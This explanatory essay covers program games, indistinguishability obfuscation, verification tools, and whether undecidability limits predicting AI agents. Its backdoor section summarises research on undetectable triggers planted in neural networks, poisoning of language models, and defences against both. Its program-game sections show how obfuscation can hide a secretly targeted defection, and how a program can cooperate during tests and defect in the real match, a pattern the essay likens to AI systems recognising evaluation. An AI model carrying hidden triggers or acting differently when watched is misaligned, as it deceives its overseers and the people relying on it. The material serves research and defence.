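Rice's theorem might suggest that running a program is the only useful thing to do with it. Barak and colleagues ask whether something similar holds for circuits. A circuit always produces an output, so trying every input settles any question about its behaviour. But a circuit with 100 input bits has about 10^30 possible inputs, so the interesting question is what a fast method can reveal.

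Rice's theorem no longer holds if "program" is replaced with "circuit" and "decide" with "decide quickly". For example, "outputs 0 when every input bit is 0" is a non-trivial property of a circuit's behaviour, but a single run decides it. Barak and colleagues therefore consider the more careful conjecture that any property of a circuit's behaviour that can be decided quickly from its code can also be decided quickly just by running the circuit.

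Barak and colleagues disproved a version of the conjecture in which the method only has to work on some circuits. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), the circuit versions of `TwoPart` and its decoy are a counterexample, because they can be told apart quickly by reading their code but not by running them. However, the method that reads their code doesn't have to give sensible answers about other circuits, so this doesn't settle the original conjecture, which they left open.

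The conjecture would be false if there were a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems. Someone with a circuit's code could then quickly work out whether it ever outputs 1, while someone who could only run the circuit might have to try almost every input.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that no polynomial-time method can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two circuits that have the same size and give the same output on every input. This hides how the author wrote the program, but it doesn't directly guarantee anything about programs that behave differently.

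With unlimited time, an obfuscator can achieve indistinguishability obfuscation by replacing each circuit with the alphabetically first circuit of the same size that behaves the same way. Equivalent circuits of the same size then become identical.

An efficient version would also be about as good as any other obfuscator. Suppose some other method, M, hides a secret in a program P. We can pad P to the length of M(P) and apply indistinguishability obfuscation. The result looks the same as an obfuscated M(P), because P and M(P) behave identically. Anyone who has M(P) could obfuscate it the same way, so the result reveals no more than M(P) does.

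For years, every proposed construction of indistinguishability obfuscation relied on new assumptions, and cryptographers broke several of them. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave the first construction that relies only on the hardness of long-studied problems. It assumes that four problems are hard even for algorithms that take somewhat more than polynomial time. Two involve solving linear equations that contain random errors. The third concerns a type of algebraic group that cryptographers already used for encryption, and the fourth concerns random-number generators in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

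This result also strengthens the case against virtual black boxes. *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2014) proved that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for all circuits, some ordinary programs can't be virtual black boxes when the reader has certain extra information. These programs include all pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key.

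Indistinguishability obfuscation is still far too slow to use for general programs. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) estimate that *Diamond iO* makes one of the slowest steps at least 2^118 times faster. That step now takes less than 10^−31 percent of the estimated running time, but another step, decryption, remains very slow. In the June 2026 version of their abstract, they still call the technique "far from practical".

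A 2026 roadmap from PSE's *Machina iO* research group sets a target of obfuscating programs with at least 64 input bits. With 20 input bits, one could publish a table of all the outputs, about a million, which would reveal nothing about the original code. With 64 bits, the table would need about 2 × 10^19 entries. But 64 bits is only about eight characters of text, and a program in a program game has to accept its opponent's entire source code.

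### A program with a secret trigger

Suppose that obfuscation were practical, and that every program in a tournament contained a long random serial number. One player has found out the serial number of a particular opponent, and submits a program that defects against that opponent and cooperates with everyone else:

```
def TriggerBot(opponent_source):
    if G(serial_number(opponent_source)) == stored_value:
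        return "D"
    return "C"
```

The function G turns a random text into one twice as long that no fast method can distinguish from a random text of the same length. The program stores the result of applying G to its target's serial number. Someone who reads the code can see that the program has a target, but can't work backwards from the stored value to find out which opponent that is.

Obfuscation can hide even the existence of a target from anyone who doesn't know its serial number:

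1. Replace the stored value with a random text of the same length. No fast method can notice the change, because the outputs of G look random.
2. A random text is almost never an output of G, since there are far more texts of that length than G has outputs. The changed program therefore almost certainly cooperates with everyone, just as CooperateBot does.
3. Indistinguishability obfuscation makes the changed program look the same as an obfuscated CooperateBot of the same length.
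4. So no fast method can tell an obfuscated TriggerBot from an obfuscated CooperateBot.

Running TriggerBot on other inputs is no more useful. If serial numbers have 64 random bits, a trillion random tests have about a 1 in 18 million chance of including the target.

However, in a one-shot program game, TriggerBot's input is the target's own source code, so the target can run TriggerBot on exactly that input. MimicBot does this, finds that TriggerBot defects and copies the move, so both players earn 1. Without the trigger, they would have earned 2 each. A target that relied on random tests and cooperated would have earned 0, and TriggerBot 3.

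FairBot_k can also handle TriggerBot if k is large enough. It only needs a proof of what TriggerBot does against it, and a record of running TriggerBot on FairBot_k's source code serves as that proof. Obfuscating TriggerBot makes the record longer but doesn't hide the result.

Three things can prevent an opponent from finding out the move this way:

- **Private randomness.** If a program tosses coins during the match, running it beforehand doesn't reveal how they will land. If it defects 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 trial runs will all show cooperation.
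- **Unknown inputs.** In a repeated game, a program's input includes moves that nobody has made yet. The trigger could be a particular sequence of those moves, or a message that only the program's author knows how to write.
- **Lack of time.** Obfuscation makes a program slower to simulate, so the opponent is more likely to miss its deadline.

### When players can change their behaviour unnoticed

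Duclaux and colleagues also study games in which players see only part of what their opponents submit. Each program receives a belief instead of the opponent's code. The belief lists programs the opponent may have submitted, with a probability for each. The game's designer decides which belief each submitted program produces. If the belief always identifies the opponent's program, the game is an ordinary program game. If the belief is the same whatever the opponent submits, choosing a program amounts to choosing a move in the base game.

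FairBot_k can be adapted to this setting by having it add up the probabilities of the programs it can prove will cooperate, and cooperate if the total reaches some threshold. But unlike the original, this version can be exploited. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and a certain cooperator and DefectBot both produce the belief "90% the cooperator, 10% DefectBot". The adapted FairBot_k then cooperates with both.

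A player has "undetectable deviations" if, whatever program they have submitted and whatever belief it receives, they could have submitted another that makes any move they like and produces the same belief in the opponent. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game. "Pure" means that players don't choose their programs at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection:

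1. Suppose that two programs cooperate with each other.
2. The first player could switch to a program that defects but produces the same belief. The second player's program would receive the same input as before, so it would still cooperate.
3. The first player would earn 3 instead of 2, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

In this game, if even one player has undetectable deviations, that player defects in every pure equilibrium. The other player then defects too, because cooperating would earn 0 and submitting DefectBot would earn more.

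When programs receive each other's full source code, no player can deviate undetected, because any change in behaviour requires a change in the text. The theorem doesn't directly cover obfuscated code, which programs receive in full but may not have time to understand. It does cover cases where opponents see only the results of tests on certain inputs and the real match always uses a different one. A player can then cooperate in every test and defect in the match. Duclaux and colleagues point out that tests can therefore deter cheating only if a program can't distinguish them from the real interaction. They compare this to the concern that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

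In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation, but they didn't determine whether this is true in general.

### Backdoors in neural networks

A trained neural network can contain something like TriggerBot's secret target. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays another company to train a network to assess loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden way to change the network's decisions. It can then sell applicants slight changes to their applications, such as altering a few digits of the loan amount, that guarantee approval.

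Goldwasser and colleagues show that such a backdoor can be undetectable in two senses. Their first method works on any network and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered network changes its decision when the input contains a valid signature. Someone who can only run the original and altered networks can't feasibly find an input on which they differ. The second method works for certain simple networks and changes only the random numbers used in training. If certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard, no fast method can detect this backdoor, even with all the network's weights and training data.

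*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this to a class of deep networks and to inspectors with unlimited computing power. The first layer of these networks compresses the input in a fixed, random way. The trainer knows a secret change that can be added to any input with almost no effect on the output. Honestly trained networks also allow such changes, but nobody can find them quickly. An inspector with unlimited time could find one, but still couldn't reliably tell whether the trainer had known it.

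The bank could instead check each application as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, model this as a game. An attacker chooses a function, receives a random input as the trigger, and alters the function so that it gives the wrong answer on the trigger but agrees with the original almost everywhere else. A defender then receives either the original function and a random input, or the altered function and the trigger, and has to tell which. The result depends on the type of function:

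- If a fast method can learn the function from examples, the defender can use the function's own answers to learn a new copy. Small samples are unlikely to include any altered answers. The defender repeats this several times and checks whether most of the copies agree with the function on the input in question.
- If the function can be any polynomial-size circuit, no fast defender can do noticeably better than guessing, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.
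- If the function is a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input, the defender only has to count the questions. A change that affects very few inputs usually has to come after many questions. In a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million leads to 30 or more questions.

The defender in this game can run the function on the exact input, as MimicBot did with TriggerBot. But in the hard case the correct answers look random, so a wrong answer doesn't stand out. MimicBot only had to predict what TriggerBot would do, whereas the bank needs to know whether the network's decision is right.

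Some backdoors are easier to uncover because the attacker can only change the labels in the training data, which is called poisoning. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the network must learn to recognise the trigger from labelled examples. A defender with the network's weights and as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognise it too. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender. The argument doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers, and a defender may struggle to collect enough examples of the trigger.

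A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a program for addition that gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. To calculate x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the results. The three answers are all right at least 55% of the time, so the user can repeat this with new random values of u and take the most common result.

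Similar methods work on networks if the correct answers roughly follow certain kinds of formula, such as a linear or polynomial one. The user needs to know that the task has this structure, without having to trust the network's trainer.

### Attaching a proof

A player who wants an opponent's trust can attach a proof that their program has some property. This can work even where running the program doesn't, because a proof can cover all future moves and coin tosses. For example, it can show that the program will cooperate in every round until its opponent defects. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the player can choose a program whose behaviour is easy to prove.

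Attaching a proof also saves the opponent from searching for one. Suppose two players adopt the rule "cooperate with any opponent that attaches a valid proof that it follows this rule". Each player can prove from their own code that their program follows the rule, and each program only has to check the other's proof. Both then cooperate. The players have to agree on the exact rule, but their programs can be completely different.

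A player can keep their program secret by using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The player first publishes a short code that commits them to one program without revealing it, and then proves in zero knowledge that this program has the required property. The referee must check that the program it runs is the one the player committed to.

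Zero-knowledge proofs of arbitrary statements are slow, but Bogdanov and colleagues expect zero-knowledge proofs to be practical for simple checks. In their example, a trainer proves that it trained a network by showing that it knows a backdoor, which is a secret change to an input that alters the network's output. Anyone given the change can check it by running the network on two inputs and comparing the outputs. A zero-knowledge proof lets the trainer repeatedly prove that it knows the change without revealing it.

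A company that trains networks for others could also prove that it followed an agreed training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues warned in 2022 that such a proof must cover the random numbers used in training, since an attacker may not need to change anything else. The customer could supply these numbers, or several servers could generate them together so that no single dishonest server controls the result. Producing the proof takes the company considerably more work than the training. The proof is also much less useful to customers who let the company decide how to train the network, because they have no agreed procedure to check the training against.

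## How far real software and neural networks can be verified

A player can attach a proof to its program only if somebody can produce one. No method of producing proofs works for every program, but players only need one that works for the programs they meet. Automatic tools can often prove useful facts about ordinary software. They can also do this for neural networks, but only those thousands of times smaller than a large language model.

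### Proving that a program halts

Programmers have built tools that try to prove that a program will halt. Take this program, which receives a whole number:

```
def Counter(i):
    while i != 0:
        i = i - 1
    return "C"
```

A termination prover can analyze a loop that subtracts 1 from an integer i until i equals 0. If i starts at 0 or above, it must reach 0, so the program halts. To prove this, the tool searches for a ranking function, which is a quantity like i that falls on every pass and can't fall forever. If i starts below 0, it moves further from 0 on each pass and the program never halts. To prove this, the tool looks for a condition that stays true once it holds and keeps the loop running, such as "i is negative". If both searches fail, the tool returns "unknown".

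Verification tools compete every year in the Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP). In 2025, the competition ran 62 tools on 33,353 tasks (Beyer and Strejček, *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation*, 2025). The tasks involved checking C programs for termination, memory errors and other faults. PROTON won the 2026 termination category, ahead of UAutomizer and AProVE, according to the competition's results page (SV-COMP, 2026).

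Another contest includes string rewriting, in which rules replace one piece of text with another. With the single rule "replace ab with ba", rewriting always stops, because each step moves an *a* to the right past a *b*. No program can decide for every set of rules whether rewriting must stop. Even so, *termCOMP '26* (Frohn, 2026) reports that a tool called MnM found 131 new proofs in 2026. The paper also lists many failed certificates (records of a proof that another program can check) and one faulty termination proof.

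Some tools can analyze programs that make random choices. Since its 2026 update, AProVE can always determine, for certain restricted classes of random rewriting rules, whether rewriting stops with probability 1. Oesterheld's program that ends a chain of simulations at random also halts with probability 1.

### How well language models predict halting

Language models can now compete with these tools. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave five models 2,328 C programs from the 2025 competition. Each model had to predict whether each program halts on every input. If it predicted an endless run, it also had to describe that run in a form that UAutomizer could check.

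The competition awards 2 points for a correct "halts", deducts 32 for a wrong one, and gives 0 for "unknown", so answering "halts" raises the expected score only when confidence is above 94%. Sultan and colleagues therefore took ten answers from each model and counted the result as "unknown" unless all the definite answers agreed. GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448, enough for second and third place behind PROTON. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, scored 225 with single answers but 2,895 with voting, because voting turned many of its mistakes into "unknown".

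The models were much worse at proving their answers. When GPT-5 correctly predicted that a program might run forever, it gave a valid description of an endless run only 41% of the time. All the models did worse on longer programs, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs with several threads. Renaming functions and variables made no difference.

On short programs, the models could often state exactly which inputs make the program run forever, such as "i is negative" for `Counter`. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 87% of these conditions right on its first attempt, and 77% when they involved products or squares.

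*CWM* (2025), which introduced another of the five models, reports that CWM and Qwen3 both predicted halting with about 94% accuracy on a set of C programs translated into Python. The researchers had expected halting to be hard to predict because it is undecidable.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are probably better. But a high benchmark score doesn't show how well a model would predict an opponent that is trying to fool it. Most of the competition's programs weren't written to mislead a predictor, whereas a contrarian program could run the model and do the opposite of its prediction. To avoid being exploited, a player can use the model only to suggest proofs, and cooperate only if a separate checker accepts one.

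### Halting on almost all programs

In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2005) proved that for one kind of Turing machine, a simple procedure solves the halting problem for almost all programs, with the share approaching 100% as the number of states grows.

Their machines have a tape with a left end, and a machine crashes if its head moves past that end. Suppose someone fills in a machine's table of rules at random:

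1. As long as the machine keeps entering new states, each step uses a rule it hasn't used before. Whether the head moves left or right is therefore like a fresh coin toss.
2. A head that moves at random from the left end will eventually move past it with probability 1. It does so within 100 steps about 92% of the time.
3. A machine with a million states has only about a 0.5% chance of repeating a state in those 100 steps.
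4. The procedure therefore runs the machine until it halts, crashes or repeats a state. In the first two cases it knows the answer. The third case becomes rarer as the number of states grows.

The result holds because almost all random machines of this kind crash early, so it helps little with programs that people write for a purpose. Bienvenu (2015) points out that it also depends on the tape having an end.

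A similar procedure can't exist for a language that ignores everything after an end marker. In such a language, adding text after the marker produces padded copies that behave like the original program. With an alphabet of 100 characters, the padded copies of a 50-character program, including its marker, make up 1 in 100^50 of all texts of any given greater length. If a tester never gave a wrong answer and its share of "unknown" answers shrank to zero as texts got longer, it would have to give a definite answer for some padded copy. Trying the copies one by one would then reveal whether the original halts. The same method would work for every program and solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

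Valmari's *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem* (2014) distinguishes testers that answer "I don't know" from those that run forever or give wrong answers. For a player, the way a tester fails matters more than its overall failure rate, because an opponent can choose a program on which it fails.

### Why checking a neural network is hard

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a fixed series of calculations, so a single run, called a forward pass, always halts. A player that knows the exact input can predict the output by running the network. It is much harder to prove something about every input in a range, such as that no slight change to an image will alter how the network classifies it.

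Many networks use units that compute ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a given range makes a ReLU network produce a given kind of output. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a logic problem known to be NP-complete, into a network. This problem asks whether true-or-false values can satisfy a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r".

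1. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false.
2. Add one unit for each clause. For "p or not q or r", it computes ReLU(q − p − r). This is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
3. Add up the results. The total is 0 exactly when every clause is true.
4. Rule out values between 0 and 1, because setting every input to 0.5 would make every clause unit output 0. For each input x, add two units that together compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). This is 0 if x is 0 or 1, and positive in between.
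5. Ask whether any input makes both the clause total and the total from step 4 equal to 0. The answer is yes exactly when the clauses can all be true together.

A fast method for checking every ReLU network would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Checking a network is no harder than NP-complete, because someone who knows which units output 0 can replace every ReLU with a linear formula, and fast methods can solve what remains.

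Verifiers avoid much of this work by calculating bounds on each unit's z. If z always lies between 1 and 3 for the inputs in question, the unit outputs z. If z always lies between −3 and −1, the unit outputs 0. Only units whose z could have either sign need separate cases. With 300 such units there could be 2^300 cases, or about 10^90, but better bounds usually remove most of them.

### Which results apply to transformers

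Language models are transformers, a type of network that reads a text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words). To write, a transformer produces one token, adds it to the text and runs again. Whether questions about it are undecidable depends on the assumptions:

| Task | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a transformer will ever stop writing | Unlimited precision and number of steps | Undecidable |
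| Decide whether any text makes it answer "yes" in one pass | Any text length, with no fixed limit on precision | Undecidable |
| The same | Any text length, fixed precision | Decidable, but no polynomial-time method works in every case |
| The same | Fixed maximum text length | Decidable by trying every text |

The first result follows from a 2021 proof by Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic that such a transformer can simulate any Turing machine. The second and third come from Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange, who studied transformers that read a text once. The third holds for certain common ways of encoding token positions.

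Real models have fixed precision and a maximum text length, so neither undecidability result applies to them directly. But trying every text is impractical, because with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10^5000 texts of 1,000 tokens.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal found that a transformer whose precision grows only with the logarithm of the text's length can't carry out every polynomial-time calculation in one pass, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Such a transformer would have to write out intermediate results to simulate an opponent's program for many steps.

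### The size of networks that tools can check

The most recent verification competition for neural networks took place in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,618 tasks involving 553 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

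The tasks included the following:

| Network | Parameters | Property to check |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about which turn to advise |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right label |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | No change of up to 1/255 in each pixel value alters the label |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to one or more pixels don't alter the label |

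Parameters are the numbers that a network learns in training. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the largest of these vision transformers. The vision transformers are closer to Kimi K2 in kind, although their designers limited them to two or three layers. VGG-16 is much larger, but its easiest verification tasks allow only one pixel to change.

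One of the sentence classifier's tasks is to recognise when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network takes those numbers as input. The verifier checks only the small network, so the result doesn't show that tools can verify language models.

The collision avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLU units each, show how much the tools have improved. When researchers first checked these networks, some properties took days and some checks never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each check.

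Designers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this can make them less accurate. The competition included networks trained to resist small changes to images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. One network, trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value, classified 84% of unaltered images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66% would keep their correct label under such changes. For a network trained to resist changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. Even with this training, 5% of 60,000 checks didn't finish within 1,000 seconds.

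Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers as they run a network, so a verifier's answer can be wrong for the network as it actually runs when an output is very close to a limit.

Writing a verifier has become much easier. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 tasks in the main track. Its creators built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

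### The falling cost of long proofs

AI agents have also made it much cheaper to write long proofs that a computer can check. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where teams have translated famous proofs into Lean and similar languages:

| Theorem | Who did the work | Time | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feit–Thompson theorem | 15 people | 6 years | |
| Feit–Thompson and three later theorems | An AI workflow, FormaTheoria | 7 months | 994,000 |
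| Fermat's Last Theorem | Dozens of AI agents | 11 days | 13 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | Dozens of AI agents, directed by staff | 24 days | 43.1 million |

The figures in the first two rows come from 韩 (2026), *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*. FormaTheoria produced about 5,000 lines a day, compared with more than a million a day in the two later projects. These rates exaggerate the difference, because machine-written proofs can be very repetitive. About 2.5 million of the lines in the Fermat proof are automatically generated boilerplate.

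Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A group led by Kevin Buzzard had been working on a computer-checked proof in Lean since 2024 and expected it to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that Claude agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded after switching to a shared map of which theorems depended on which. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

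The classification of finite simple groups lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that formalizing it exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments and many minor ones.

These projects suggest that a player could soon attach a very long proof to its program at an affordable cost. They are less encouraging for FairBot, because the agents worked on theorems already known to be true and had a published proof to follow. FairBot has neither advantage, and it must rule out every proof within its budget before defecting.

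A proof is also only as reliable as the program that checks it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean, since fixed, that let a very short invalid proof of the theorem pass. Anthropic used two separate checkers, which makes such an error less likely. In a program game, players would have reason to look for these bugs, since an invalid proof of cooperation could make FairBot cooperate with a defector.

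### What to prove about a trained network

It is often unclear what statement to prove about a trained network. Fermat's Last Theorem, by contrast, fits on one line, and mathematicians agree on what it means. The Claude agents could therefore spend all their effort on the proof, and a program could confirm that they had proved the right statement.

Nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a stop sign, so verifiers usually check a substitute, such as whether the network's label stays the same when each pixel changes slightly. A network can pass this check for every photograph in a test set and still misread a new one. It could also contain a backdoor that responds to inputs outside the ranges checked.

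Some useful statements about networks are short and precise. "This network outputs C when it receives this source code" is one, and a single run can check it if the network is deterministic. "This network will cooperate in every round until its opponent defects" is also precise, but a proof has to cover every possible history of the game. "This network will deal honestly with its users" covers far more situations, and nobody knows how to turn it into a precise statement about the network's outputs.

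Even when the property to be proved is stated precisely, a proof about a network may be harder to organise than one in mathematics. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem consists of thousands of intermediate theorems that people can state and reuse in other proofs. Training a network produces millions or billions of numbers with no such explanation of why they work, so verifiers mostly have to calculate bounds and split the problem into cases. A shorter proof may exist for a particular network, but finding it would probably require a much better understanding of what the network has learned.

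## Whether undecidability limits real AI agents

Some researchers argue that the halting problem and Rice's theorem will always prevent reliable prediction of AI systems. Others reply that these theorems are about all possible programs, but a player faces one opponent, which runs on a finite computer and must move before a deadline.

### The argument that the limits apply

*Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, objects to stories in which one AI learns how another makes decisions by reading its source code. Its example is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI threatens to punish people who didn't help create it. Such blackmail seems to require knowing how the target makes decisions, and by Rice's theorem no program can work this out for every target. The post adds that an agent couldn't learn this even about its own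 clone. But CliqueBot can cooperate safely with its clone just by comparing their source code.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the same theory to AI safety. Suppose that a function could always tell whether a given program would harm people. Their proof tests it on this program:

```
def HaltHarm(T, I):
    run(T, I)
    harm_humans()
```

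Like DelayedCooperator, HaltHarm reaches its last line only if the machine it runs halts, so a function that could decide whether HaltHarm does harm would solve the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent AI must be able to simulate any Turing machine and that it has at least one way to harm people. They conclude that no procedure can block such an AI in every case where it would do harm and in no other case.

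Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the paper, gives a practical version of the argument in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. A check that never finished would be unusable because nobody could tell whether it was still analysing the threat. Operators could solve this by setting a deadline and rejecting any system whose check hadn't finished by then, but they would also block some safe systems.

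Later papers apply the argument to alignment, or whether an AI system does what people intend. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, extend limits on predicting whether a program halts to predicting harmful behaviour, for AI systems that people trust to be accurate. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) recommends teaching students that guarantees of "aligned" behaviour can never be total.

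Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, argue that perfect alignment is unattainable for sufficiently general AI. They suggest letting agents with different goals compete, so that none dominates. In their ten debates on ethical questions, open models changed their opinions more often than proprietary ones. The debates didn't test whether having agents with different goals prevents harm.

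*Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives a more everyday example. No method can decide, for every possible agent program, whether the agent stays within its refund limit. But a shop can enforce the limit without predicting this, because its payment system can keep a running total and refuse any refund that would exceed the limit. A player in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma can't block the opponent's defection, so prediction matters more there.

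### Every program or the one at hand

People who replied to the LessWrong post pointed out that Rice's theorem doesn't prevent proofs about specific programs. For example, anyone can prove that a program consisting only of "return 0" halts. One reply mentions languages such as Coq, which accept only programs that they can verify will halt.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes the same point against Alfonseca and colleagues. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras' theorem. A co-author of the response wrote on LessWrong that the original argument "proves too much", because it implies that nobody can show anything about any program. But a participant in *the essentialism of lesswrong* complains that people on the forum can't deal with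 Rice's theorem because they are unwilling to accept results about limits.

The reply is a good answer to the LessWrong post but only a partial answer to Alfonseca and colleagues, because even a single program can be unpredictable if it might receive infinitely many inputs. For example, no method can predict what a Python interpreter will do with every script. The same is true of an AI agent that runs whatever code it receives.

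CSER answers that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary code. This would be a serious restriction, since many agents now write and run code. It is also stricter than necessary. If an agent runs scripts only in a sandbox and ignores their results, we can show that the scripts are harmless without predicting what they do. The ability to simulate any Turing machine therefore makes an AI's safety undecidable only if the AI can also do harm that depends on a simulation's result.

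Even a program with no input can be hard to judge. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines an AI assistant that submits programs to a gatekeeper, who must reject any program that would ever open a safe. One program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. A test run that reached 2,000,004 found none. Computer scientists wouldn't call a single question like this undecidable, but a gatekeeper who doesn't know the answer still can't tell whether to reject the program.

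People do sometimes settle hard cases of the halting problem. Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 Turing machines with five states that seemed to run forever, although nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, determined whether each machine of that size halts, with a proof checked in Coq. Still, no single algorithm can do this for machines of every size.

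### Finite does not mean cheap

Any computer with finite memory is predictable in principle, but one with a million bits can have 2^1,000,000 states. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* that a limit of around 2^80 would be more useful.

Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about programs with m bits of memory needs roughly m bits of memory itself, and can take about 2^m steps. A small agent therefore can't reliably check every larger one. Even with a deadline, no method that is always right can be much faster than running the program until time is up.

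Neural networks have similar worst cases. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof that checking even simple properties of one type of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete, which means the hardest cases need an exponential amount of memory. Großmann acknowledges that such results don't make every system or property hard to check.

A player who has to move today can't use an answer that would take longer than the age of the universe to compute, so an extremely long computation has the same effect as undecidability. But better methods can shorten the computation for many programs, and designers can choose programs that are quick to check.

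### Systems that are sure to halt

Melo and colleagues argue that developers should build AI systems that are certain to halt, instead of trying to check arbitrary ones. A single run of a neural network already halts. If its input has at most L bits, someone could in principle check all 2^L inputs. It would take much less computation to pass each output through a "judge", a function that tests whether the output is acceptable, and replace rejected outputs with a harmless standard one.

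Agents are harder to check because they run a model repeatedly, and the loop may never end. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that networks with only four units per layer can simulate any Turing machine if they run repeatedly. To make sure the loop ends, Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

But guaranteeing that a program halts isn't enough to make its alignment decidable. Suppose a program receives a number n, runs some machine M for n steps, and does harm if M has halted by then. This program halts on every input, but it is harmless on every input only if M never halts. Designers therefore have to limit the length of the input too, as in the example with L bits. Alignment is then decidable, although Melo and colleagues acknowledge that checking it may still take far too long.

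In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) criticises this proposal on the grounds that checking one finite system can be PSPACE-hard and that no algorithm can verify a safety property across all possible finite systems. Melo and colleagues had already conceded the computational difficulty. As for the second criticism, a company that deploys one system doesn't need a guarantee about all of them.

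Gumbau Mezquita's stronger point is about AI systems that rewrite their own code. Such a system may turn into one that nobody has checked, and no general method can predict whether it will still be safe after its next change. Designers could allow only changes that come with a proof of safety. This would block some safe changes, and Gumbau Mezquita argues that a system restricted this way is no longer fully general. Nobody knows how much ability it would lose in practice.

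### Who chooses the hard cases

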